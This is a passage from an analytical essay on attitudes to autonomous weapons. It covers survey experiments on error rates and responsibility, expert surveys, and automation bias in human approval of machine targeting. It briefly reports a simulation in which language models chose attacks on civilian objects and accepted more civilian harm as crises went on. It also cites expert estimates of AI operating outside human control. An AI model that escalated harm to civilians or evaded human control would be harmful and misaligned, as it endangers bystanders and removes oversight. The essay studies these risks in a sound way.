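A similar poll in 2017 had found 56 percent opposed, so Amnesty International concluded that opposition was growing. However, the earlier poll did not cover Colombia, Israel or the Netherlands (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Adding these three countries to the other 23 could explain only part of the five-point increase, especially as Israelis were less opposed than average. Opposition probably did grow, but by less than five points.

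### An experiment with error rates

None of these polls shows whether people would change their minds if they learned that the machine made fewer mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this in June 2022 with an online survey of 999 Americans.

Everyone read about an invented United Nations operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander could attack it with either of two drones. A pilot would choose the target by remote control for one drone, and a computer program would choose it for the other. Everyone also read that the attack might kill civilians by mistake.

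The researchers then randomly assigned people to five groups. The control group learned nothing more, while the other four saw percentages, supposedly from earlier operations, for the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers kept these figures fairly low because people might have considered an attack with a high risk of such mistakes indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian. Finally, everyone had to choose one of the two drones, even if they wanted neither.

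| What the researchers added | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about error rates (control group) | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
| The same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | about 16% |
| The remote-controlled drone carries a somewhat higher risk | about 60% |
| The remote-controlled drone carries a much higher risk | about 65% |

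The researchers reported only the 7 percent directly, and the other shares are approximations based on their odds ratios. The odds are the share of people choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the other one, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Moving from equal risk to a modest advantage for the autonomous drone gave an odds ratio of 10.24. The odds rose from about 0.15 to about 1.55, so this one piece of information raised the share choosing the autonomous drone from roughly one person in eight to three in five, which is a large increase but not a tenfold one.

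Making the advantage larger had little further effect (odds ratio 1.241), and chance could easily explain a difference of that size. People apparently cared which drone was safer but didn't care very much by what margin. This looks a little like probability neglect, though it concerns ordinary mistakes. Another explanation is that nearly everyone whom an error rate could persuade had already switched.

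Part of the aversion comes from the belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. In a separate sample, 300 Americans who read the same story without any figures guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had about a 55 percent risk of hitting the wrong target and the remote-controlled drone about 37 percent. Many respondents in the main survey gave the same reason in their written explanations. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet."

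Beliefs about risk do not explain all of the preference for a human pilot. When the risks were equal, about seven people in eight still chose the pilot, and in the sample of 300, people who guessed that the risks were equal also tended to choose the pilot. Telling people that the risks were equal may have slightly increased support for the autonomous drone compared with telling them nothing (odds ratio 2.011). But this result disappeared when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the figures, or when they adjusted the sample to better match the American population.

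About a third of people chose the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer. They may have disbelieved the figures, objected to machines that kill, or feared something worse than an ordinary mistake. We can't tell which from the error rates alone.

The survey has other limits. Participants had to choose between two drones, so their answers show which one they preferred, not whether they approved of either. The 7 percent therefore does not mean that 93 percent want a ban. The targets were suspected insurgents, whom few Americans would sympathise with. The participants were also better educated than the general population, as 63 percent held a degree, compared with 48 percent of Americans.

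The results are hard to reconcile with the reasons people give in polls. When Ipsos repeated its survey in 2020, 66 percent of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line, and only 42 percent were worried about technical malfunctions. Yet in the experiment a lower error rate won over many people. It may be easy to hold a moral line in a poll, where doing so has no downside, and harder when the alternative kills more civilians. Threshold deontologists would behave this way, although people in the experiment may have given up a belief about accuracy rather than a moral principle.

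### Responsibility and dignity

The experiment also tested two of the objections that do not depend on accidents. One group read that both drones carried the same risk, and that the officers responsible for minimising that risk would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. If people oppose autonomous weapons because nobody will answer for the deaths, this should have reassured them. It had no clear effect (the odds ratio of 1.219 could easily be due to chance), and the researchers found no effect in a second, larger sample either.

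People may still care about responsibility. In that second sample of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55 percent said the same of moral responsibility. But those who thought so were no more likely than others to choose the human pilot. Only eight of the 216 people in the original control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. A sentence about accountable officers may also be too weak to reassure anyone who doubts that armies punish their own.

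Some people may blame the machine. According to *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a news report on research led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry at the University of Essex, people held a robot more responsible for the same deaths when the researchers described it as more advanced. Sparrow argued that nobody can justly blame such a machine. People evidently do, which might make a gap in responsibility harder to notice even though it remains.

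To test whether concern for dignity was related to people's choices, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed their participants again a month later, and 836 responded. Participants rated how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also read about a fictional plan to use an autonomous execution machine in prisons, and said whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those whose average scores showed more concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

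The link is weaker evidence than it seems. Believing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as opposing autonomous weapons, so the questions partly measure the opinion they are supposed to explain. The link also disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population, and it was not significant in the groups where the autonomous drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing. Ordinary people may share the philosophers' unease without describing it in terms of dignity.

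### Newer surveys

Most of this research is American and concerns attacks on terrorists. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from their institute, Peace Research Center Prague, people in China were more supportive overall, but information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the kind of enemy had no significant effect. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to Americans or to their feelings about terrorists, though the summary doesn't give the size of the effects.

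People oppose these weapons for different reasons. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts attitudes by whether people hold them as moral convictions and whether they concern what the weapon is or what it does. One person may feel it is morally wrong to let a machine kill at all, while another feels just as strongly that killing civilians is wrong and would accept a machine that killed fewer of them. Moral conviction was common in two American surveys, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A strong moral feeling about these weapons is therefore not always an unconditional objection to them.

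*Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) reports an experiment on other weapons that varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness of a strike and the type of weapon. Expected deaths mattered most, but people also relied heavily on the type of weapon, even when the other features of the strike changed. If people think about autonomous weapons in the same way, many would keep some aversion to them however accurate they became, as about a third did in the drone experiment. This too is an inference, because the types of weapon Herzog lists do not include autonomous ones.

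The broadest recent survey covers military uses of artificial intelligence in general. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in January 2026 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. People rated how appropriate they found six uses, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

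That autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The 2018 survey, which found 61 percent opposition, used a different question, so comparing the two cannot show whether opinion has softened. The defence system rated here attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which makes it more like a ship's gun in automatic mode than the swarm in Case B.

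General opinions of artificial intelligence best predicted support for the six uses taken together. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of the technology's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to letting machines decide who dies predicted opposition to the autonomous system, but it had almost no relation to support for the six uses together, since most of them leave that decision to people.

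Contrary to their prediction, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought artificial intelligence more dangerous were more willing to let armies use it. Each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. The association was also positive for the autonomous lethal system alone.

One possible explanation is that people who think the technology is dangerous do not want to face an enemy who has it when their own army does not. This would fit other research, including *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), which links the perception of outside threats to support for autonomous weapons. Another is that some people see artificial intelligence as powerful in every way, and so rate both its risks and its usefulness highly. Jungherr and colleagues admit that a survey taken at one moment cannot be used to tell which of these explanations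 is right. Some people may also give high marks to most statements in a questionnaire, which could produce a small positive link by itself.

The result is also weaker evidence about fear of autonomous weapons than it first appears. The questions about risk mentioned lost jobs, manipulated voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity, but not a weapon that fails. Someone may worry about all those things and support military artificial intelligence, yet still be terrified of a swarm of weapons that nobody can recall.

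### The disasters missing from the questions

The experiments that vary risk vary only the risk of ordinary mistakes, in which a drone takes a civilian for an insurgent. They do not describe a fault that makes a thousand drones fail together, an enemy who takes control of them, or two countries' machines starting a war. The experiments therefore show that many people will accept an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes, but not whether the same people would accept it if it also carried a very small chance of a massacre.

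A better experiment could reuse the two invented swarms, one whose drones fail separately and one whose drones fail together. Some participants would read that the first swarm wrongly kills about ten people in each attack, and others that the second has a 1 in 100 chance per attack of wrongly killing 1,000. The expected deaths are equal, so much stronger opposition to the second swarm would probably be due to the size of the possible disaster. Other groups would read the same descriptions with human pilots in place of the software, to test whether people fear a catastrophe more when a machine causes it.

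The researchers could also ask how controllable and how familiar each swarm seemed, which would finally measure dread and unknown risk for these weapons. To test for probability neglect, they could tell another group that the chance of the massacre was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. If opposition stayed the same, people would be reacting to the massacre and ignoring its odds. That result would not settle whether a government should give such a fear any weight.

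## How experts judge, and whether fear should count

Surveys of experts find a good deal of worry about autonomous weapons, though few of the surveys cover the weapons in any detail. A government would have a good reason to discount the public's fear if people who know these weapons well were calm about them.

### What researchers, officials and soldiers think

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at two leading conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military projects.

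For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and compared their answers with the British public's. The researchers were much more hopeful, with only 9 percent thinking that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 percent of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers were also much less enthusiastic about government money for military AI than for health care and education. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and fewer than one in twelve of those invited took part, but it suggests that experts and the public disagree more about what AI is good for than about what could go wrong.

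The newest survey covers people closer to government. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 American specialists between April and July 2026, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. The survey found that:

- 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 70 percent would forbid AI to start military action that could escalate between states.
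- 56 percent would forbid lethal autonomy without human authorisation.
- 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed.

These specialists ranked AI speeding up operations beyond commanders' control as the top military risk, followed by fully autonomous lethal systems. They were evidently more worried about a machine starting a war than about one killing somebody. But only about a third of them specialised in defence and weapons. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI.

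The experts disagreed widely about probabilities. Asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, they gave a median answer of 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, misreported this as 33 percent of them expecting it to happen. The question concerned AI in general, so neither version can be used to estimate the chance that a weapon will fail.

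People in uniform are not reliably keener on autonomous weapons than civilians are. In Carpenter's 2013 poll, 73 percent of active-duty American personnel were opposed, against 68 percent of all Americans who had an opinion. (Leaving out the undecided is what raises the public's figure from 55 percent to 68.)

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked more than 800 Australian officer cadets in early 2019 whether they would go into combat in a team that included robots. If a person controlled everything the robot did, 3.3 percent were unwilling. If the robot could use force in a predefined area according to its programming, 51.7 percent were still willing. If the robot met the usual definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon, 41.9 percent of navy cadets, 48.2 percent of army cadets and 50 percent of air force cadets were unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt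 describe the unwilling cadets as a majority, but weighting the three figures by the number of cadets in each service gives about 47 percent. The rest were willing or unsure.

The cadets' reasons were mostly practical. More than 86 percent considered targeting accuracy an important risk and 83 percent said the same of safety, but only 59 percent did so of accountability. Between 83 and 89 percent thought reducing harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians would be an important benefit of robots, while fewer than 12 percent thought so about reducing harm to enemy fighters. Few of the cadets would have been persuaded by Wood's argument that a good enough machine should wound instead of kill.

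A person can refuse to serve beside a robot without thinking that no army should have one. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may also approve systems they do not trust. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that American service members doubted the merits of teaming up with AI in an imagined war against a nearly equal power. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied AI that helps senior officers make strategic decisions, rather than weapons that choose targets.

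We therefore know roughly what experts worry about and what they would forbid, but very little about what a minister would most like to know, which is how likely experts think it is that a thousand drones will fail together.

### How insiders go wrong

Experts know things the public does not, such as how often a sensor confuses two radars. They are also prone to mistakes of their own, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 illustrates most of them.

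Experts can be overconfident. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost two in 135 flights.

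The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower mistake, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. After several flights, engineers found that gas had damaged the seals, but the shuttles had come back safely, so they began to treat some damage as normal. Each such flight made the next one seem more acceptable. Then NASA launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, and a seal failed.

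Something similar could easily happen in Case A (the anti-radar munitions at sea). Suppose a munition strays one kilometre outside its search area in one exercise and two kilometres in the next, both times over empty water. The navy might widen the permitted margin instead of finding out why the munition strayed.

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the method for clean records, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent, though it may have felt like proof of safety. Similarly, an army that has used a weapon for ten years without a disaster can say that disasters are not frequent, but it may be tempted to say that they do not happen.

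Professional interest makes this worse. The engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA, the company's customer, objected. People whose careers depend on a project can stop asking awkward questions about it without anyone having to lie.

It is less clear how far this affects judgements of autonomous weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. This may be because they have an interest in believing it, because they know something others don't, or because optimists are more likely to join companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that many respondents thought the US government lacked the expertise to check its suppliers' claims. Interests can also lead people to exaggerate a danger,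 since campaigners need donations and safety researchers need grants.

These mistakes do not mean that outsiders judge better. Feynman's engineers were experts too, and they were nearly right. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step away. So a minister who wants an honest estimate should talk to the people who test and repair the weapon as well as those who present it.

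### The reliable machine and the runaway machine

Scharre thinks two intuitions shape much of the debate about these weapons. One is that machines are reliable. Autopilots have made flying safer, while human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when he wrote. The other is that machines run out of control. Science fiction encourages this idea, and so does ordinary life, for example when an alarm clock works exactly as set but its owner oversleeps because he set it for the evening instead of the morning.

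Both intuitions can be right about the same machine. It follows its instructions exactly, so it may do better than a person under normal conditions but fail badly in unexpected ones. A person who notices that an order no longer makes sense may stop. In Case B (the swarm in a town), an engineer who cites the average error rate and a resident who fears the umbrella fault are thinking about different parts of the same record.

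The most direct challenge to the fear of a runaway machine is *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a report for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the navy. Lewis argues that common fears either do not match the technology or ignore how armed forces use weapons. Apocalyptic warnings depend on general AI, meaning a machine that can reason about anything as a person can, whereas real weapons have narrow abilities. Human control also involves much more than one person's decision to fire, because commanders set a weapon's purpose, lawyers and planners restrict its targets, and engineers test it before use.

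His best evidence comes from Afghanistan, where General Stanley McChrystal changed the guidance and training of international forces to protect civilians. Planners chose positions that made heavy weapons less necessary and spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. The forces killed fewer civilians, partly because soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. An army could restrict autonomous weapons in the same way, as in Case A.

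This usefully corrects the idea that armies deploy robots without careful planning. But a drone can mistake umbrellas for rifles without having general AI. Good planning makes such a mistake less likely, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop it once the swarm is in the air. Lewis partly agrees, because his list of risks includes the lack of a human operator to override problems, and communication failures that could cause escalation between states. He also relies on slow, careful procurement, which took an average of 91 months for American programmes, but an army that is losing a war may not wait that long.

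He called general AI a distant goal, citing a researcher's estimate of 50 to 250 years. That assumption now looks doubtful, because the median specialist in the 2026 survey expected something like general AI by 2032. The newer forecast may be wrong too, but it is no longer safe to dismiss a fear merely because it involves general AI.

Lewis compares the debate to an oil company that made its employees put lids on their coffee cups and then had one of the worst oil spills in history. This is a fair criticism of people who worry about robots with a will of their own and never ask about software updates, but not of people who worry about a weapon that nobody can recall.

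### Whether fear is evidence

Scholars of risk disagree about whether people's fear is just ignorance or might also be evidence of something the experts have left out.

Sunstein treats public fear largely as a source of error. Frightened people neglect probability, so they demand expensive protection from unlikely dangers and overlook more common ones. He thinks a democratic government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes, and should weigh costs and benefits with help from people who understand the evidence. He accepts that fear is itself a harm, because frightened people suffer and change how they live. But if people are terrified of Case A because they think the munitions might fly inland, when in fact the munitions carry too little fuel to reach the coast, the government should explain this instead of cancelling the weapon.

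Slovic agrees that the public often lacks information, but he thinks its idea of risk is richer than the experts'. In his hazard surveys, experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year, while other people's ratings also reflected the qualities behind dread, such as lack of consent and control. It seems reasonable to care about these qualities. A surgeon and a mugger may expose someone to the same chance of death, but the surgeon has the person's consent.

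The philosopher Sabine Roeser gives emotions a larger role. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether a risk is acceptable is a moral question, which a count of expected deaths cannot settle.
2. The answer depends partly on consent, fairness and whether anyone can reverse the harm.
3. Emotions such as fear, sympathy and indignation help people notice these things.
4. So an emotion can be evidence that a risk is morally worse than the count suggests.

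Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, but thinks that reflection and other emotions can correct them. The difficulty with the third step is that people also feel fear because something is strange or because they have seen a film about it, and this fear may feel much the same. Slovic's later work shows that feelings can also be too weak, as people often care less about each victim when there are very many.

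In Case B, the townspeople have not agreed to the attack and nobody can bring the dead back to life, but this would be just as true if the army shelled the town. If people fear the swarm only for those two reasons, their fear is a good reason to object to war in towns but no special reason to object to autonomy. Fear of an attack that nobody can call off for thirty minutes does bear on autonomy, because people could call off a supervised swarm within that time, which matters when a shared fault appears.

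A fear might also deserve respect simply because people have it. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* examines an argument like this, based on respect for public opinion and conventional attitudes rather than on the victim's dignity. The argument doesn't need to show that the revulsion is accurate. But people have also felt revulsion at harmless things, including marriages between people of different races, so respecting a feeling cannot always mean acting on it.

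### The Martens clause and the public conscience

The Martens clause, which campaigners cite against autonomous weapons, first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, after a dispute about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The clause provided that where the treaty had no rule, people remained under the protection of principles derived from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

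Lawyers disagree about what legal effect the Martens Clause has today. As Lewis explains, some think later treaties have made it redundant. Others use it to interpret existing law, so that a weapon is not automatically permitted just because no treaty forbids it. On the broadest reading, the clause is an independent source of law, and a weapon could be unlawful because it offends the public conscience. Campaigners need something close to that reading for their strongest claim, but the United States, Britain and Russia reject that reading.

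Even on that reading, somebody has to find out what the public conscience requires. Human Rights Watch has cited opinion polls as evidence. Lewis objects that opinions of new technology change quickly, and cites polls from the 1990s in which about half of respondents feared technology. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people stopped fearing computers partly through using them every day, while poison gas has been familiar for a long time and is still condemned.

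A better objection is that people's answers depend on the question. Galliott and Wyatt note that opposition in Horowitz's 2016 study fell from 48 to 27 percent when the question described weapons that protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed if another country was developing them. The survey in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) included a middle option, researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, which 49 percent chose. Only 21 percent favoured deployment.

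Carpenter answers, on Duck of Minerva, that opinion differs from conscience. Some Americans will accept torture if a pollster describes a ticking bomb and assumes torture works, but she does not conclude that they have no conscience about it. She prefers to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers. In her survey, opponents of autonomous weapons tended to give moral reasons and supporters mostly practical ones, so she concludes that the public conscience favours caution.

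Asking people for their reasons helps, but it does not solve the problem. Someone who says it is wrong to let a machine kill may really be objecting to its mistakes, as many people in the drone experiment apparently were.

Experts could also speak for the public conscience, but Sparrow worries that they may be loyal to the countries with the most advanced technology. A unanimous resolution of the United Nations General Assembly would carry more authority, though it would express the views of governments rather than the public. Sparrow prefers an open debate in which people must give reasons, and Lewis agrees despite their other differences. That seems right, and although a poll is a good reason to hold such a debate, it is a poor substitute for one.

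### Checking fear and confidence

Most fears about these weapons combine a claim about what will happen with a claim about what is acceptable. Separating the two lets us test the factual claim and argue about the value claim. Confidence in a weapon should be separated in the same way, because "this weapon is safe" means both that it rarely fails and that somebody has decided the remaining failures are tolerable.

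| What somebody might say | Factual claim to test | Value claim to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| "The swarm could massacre the town." | One fault could make many drones attack bystanders. Engineers can look for it in rain, smoke and staged deception. | Nobody should impose even a small chance of this on people who have not agreed to it. |
| "The machines will turn against us." | The software could attack its own side. Engineers can check whether a fault, a false signal or an intruder could cause this. | People should keep control even of a machine that works well. |
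| "The munition has never failed." | It fails rarely. After 300 realistic missions, the ceiling is about 1 in 100. | A rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable over open sea. |
| "It will save our soldiers." | The army would lose fewer soldiers than it would by other means. | Their safety justifies the added danger to the townspeople. |

The check is most useful when one side's factual claim fails. If tests show that the munitions in Case A cannot reach the coast, fear of attacks on coastal towns should lose its influence, however many people share it. Likewise, if all 300 missions took place in calm weather with no other ships nearby, the navy's confidence should lose as much influence.

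If people are still afraid after they have understood and believed the test results, their fear is more likely to reflect a value. They should be able to say what that value is and whether they would also apply it to artillery. An officer who is still confident after the tests have gone badly should be able to give the same kind of explanation.

Some factual claims cannot be tested in time, such as whether an enemy will find a shared fault within a month. In such cases, nobody should treat the public's alarm or the contractor's calm as proof of what will happen.

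## Comparing autonomous weapons with human decisions and with abstaining

Even a well-tested error rate for an autonomous weapon means little until we know what the army would do instead. It could send soldiers, use the same machines with a person approving each attack, or not attack at all. A weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 100 missions is a good choice if soldiers would do so once in ten, but not if they would do so once in 1,000. Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with soldiers at their worst, while opponents tend to compare them with an alert, well-informed person at the controls.

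### A soldier without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), does not expect machines to behave perfectly in war. He thinks they could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, for six reasons:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may have better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that works through walls.
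- It has no fear or anger.
- It need not twist new information to fit what it already believes, as people under stress often do. Arkin calls this mistake scenario fulfilment.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It can watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes, which might deter them.

His evidence about people comes mainly from the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq that Wood also cites. About a tenth of the troops said they had hit or kicked a civilian or damaged property unnecessarily, and angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen percent thought troops should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. *Warfare* (2026) still relies on those last two figures but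 says that up to that many "would not report" a comrade, although some of them may have been undecided.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, and the figure about anger supports Arkin's third reason. But several of his other reasons also apply to weapons with a person in the loop. A drone pilot on another continent is in no danger and can also hold fire. Better sensors can inform a person, and an unarmed robot can report crimes. Full autonomy adds speed and removes the influence of anger and stubborn belief at the moment of firing. Arkin would reply that remote pilots have committed abuses too, and that distance can make killing feel unreal.

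Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians, and some of them are the motives of commanders rather than of frightened soldiers. Armies have killed civilians to punish a population or to gain a military advantage. A robot would carry out such a policy even without hatred, whereas some soldiers would refuse. Arkin also cites a claim that only 15 percent of a group of American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, and treats this as a military weakness. Historians have since questioned the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, that reluctance must sometimes protect civilians.

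There is much less evidence about machines. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin explains that his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and calls the work "baby-steps". His list of unsolved problems still included telling fighters from civilians and recognising people who were no longer able to fight.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions for imaginary countries. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on (the average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones), so this kind of escalation does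 not require anger. However, these were general-purpose models that are now out of date, and they planned campaigns rather than recognising targets through a camera. The study also compared the models only with each other, so it does not settle whether software makes better decisions than human officers.

To test Arkin's claim properly, an army would send soldiers and machines separately into the same staged town, with the same bystanders and the same enemy tricks, and count the mistakes each makes. Neither Arkin nor Drinkall reports such a test, so the claim, though plausible for some tasks, is unproven.

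Arkin is also more cautious than people who cite him sometimes suggest. In a later article, he recommends these weapons only for high-intensity wars between states and for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and he did not expect it to be ready soon for counterinsurgency, in which fighters live among civilians. Case B (the drone swarm in a town) looks a lot like counterinsurgency, so the best-known advocate of these weapons offers little support for it.

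### The Vincennes

Arkin thinks scenario fulfilment helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The warship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the crew were under severe stress and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The same newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the official investigation found the crew misinterpreted the data from Aegis, and so mistook a slow airliner climbing in a civilian corridor for a fast jet descending towards them.

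The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the computer contributed to this. The computer had been tracking the airliner as number 4474, but then switched to the number that another American ship, the USS Sides, was using for it, and gave 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain of the Vincennes asked what 4474 was doing, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

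Meanwhile, the captain of the Sides had worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner. He did not say so, because he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with their more advanced radar, had better information.

People draw opposite lessons from this. Arkin thinks stress led the crew to disregard good data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) similarly says that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. According to the navy's history, the computer contributed to the mistake by reassigning the airliner's number to another aircraft, whose accurate data the crew then took for the airliner's. A computer acting alone would probably not have confused its own numbers, so it might have spared the airliner. But the Patriot's software mistook a descending British jet for a missile in 2003, so handing the whole decision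 to a computer would not reliably prevent such accidents either.

### Petrov

The usual example in favor of human decisions is Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. His orders were to report an attack, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

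It is easy to exaggerate what Petrov prevented. Scharre wrote in 2016 that it was unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done, but the introduction to a 2025 interview with Scharre by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez states that a report would almost certainly have triggered a retaliatory strike. Petrov's story is also famous because he guessed correctly. If an officer had dismissed a true warning, that case would be an argument for the machine, and one example of good judgement does not show how often people would get it right.

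Petrov compared the alarm with how an American attack would plausibly begin, which the system was not built to do. A programmer could have written a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks, but only after thinking of the problem. People can also look for independent evidence. In 1979 a training tape left in an American computer convinced officers for a time that a Soviet attack was under way, until they checked with early-warning radars and found nothing.

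A person can sometimes call off an attack in seconds. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American crew was steering a bomb by camera towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. This is good evidence that a person can act as a fail-safe, but the officer was already guiding the bomb by hand and watching closely, unlike someone who merely approves a machine's suggestions.

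### Approving what the machine suggests

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice when they could have seen that it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the finding that people make more of these mistakes when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so making a weapon more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain.

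People who only monitor a machine also lose track of what it is doing. Their attention wanders when nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. When the machine fails, they have to work out what has gone wrong before they can respond. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, a confusing name here because it affects people who are officially in or on the loop.

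Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. The cadets had ten or seven seconds for each picture. An adviser, described as either a human analyst or an AI, then usually gave an opinion. This advice was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers after receiving it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the civilians still followed the AI's wrong advice in 9 percent of trials.

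The cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when they read that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues think military education may help people use AI more carefully. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so they had less reason to take advice. The experiment shows that automation bias is not inevitable, but the cadets were not under fire, and they looked at ten pictures rather than hundreds.

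An invented version of Case B shows how approval can become a formality. Fifty operators each check targets for 20 drones, and all the drones find their targets within three minutes, so each operator has nine seconds per target. If the software is wrong once in 100 times, and its errors are independent, about four operators in five will see no mistakes during the attack. After a few such attacks, most operators will have learned that pressing "approve" is nearly always right.

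Armies can make human approval of strikes more meaningful by giving operators fewer targets, more time and a separate source of information. They can also insert false targets during training, much as airports test security staff with images of fake weapons. Without such measures, human approval is unlikely to save a misidentified civilian.

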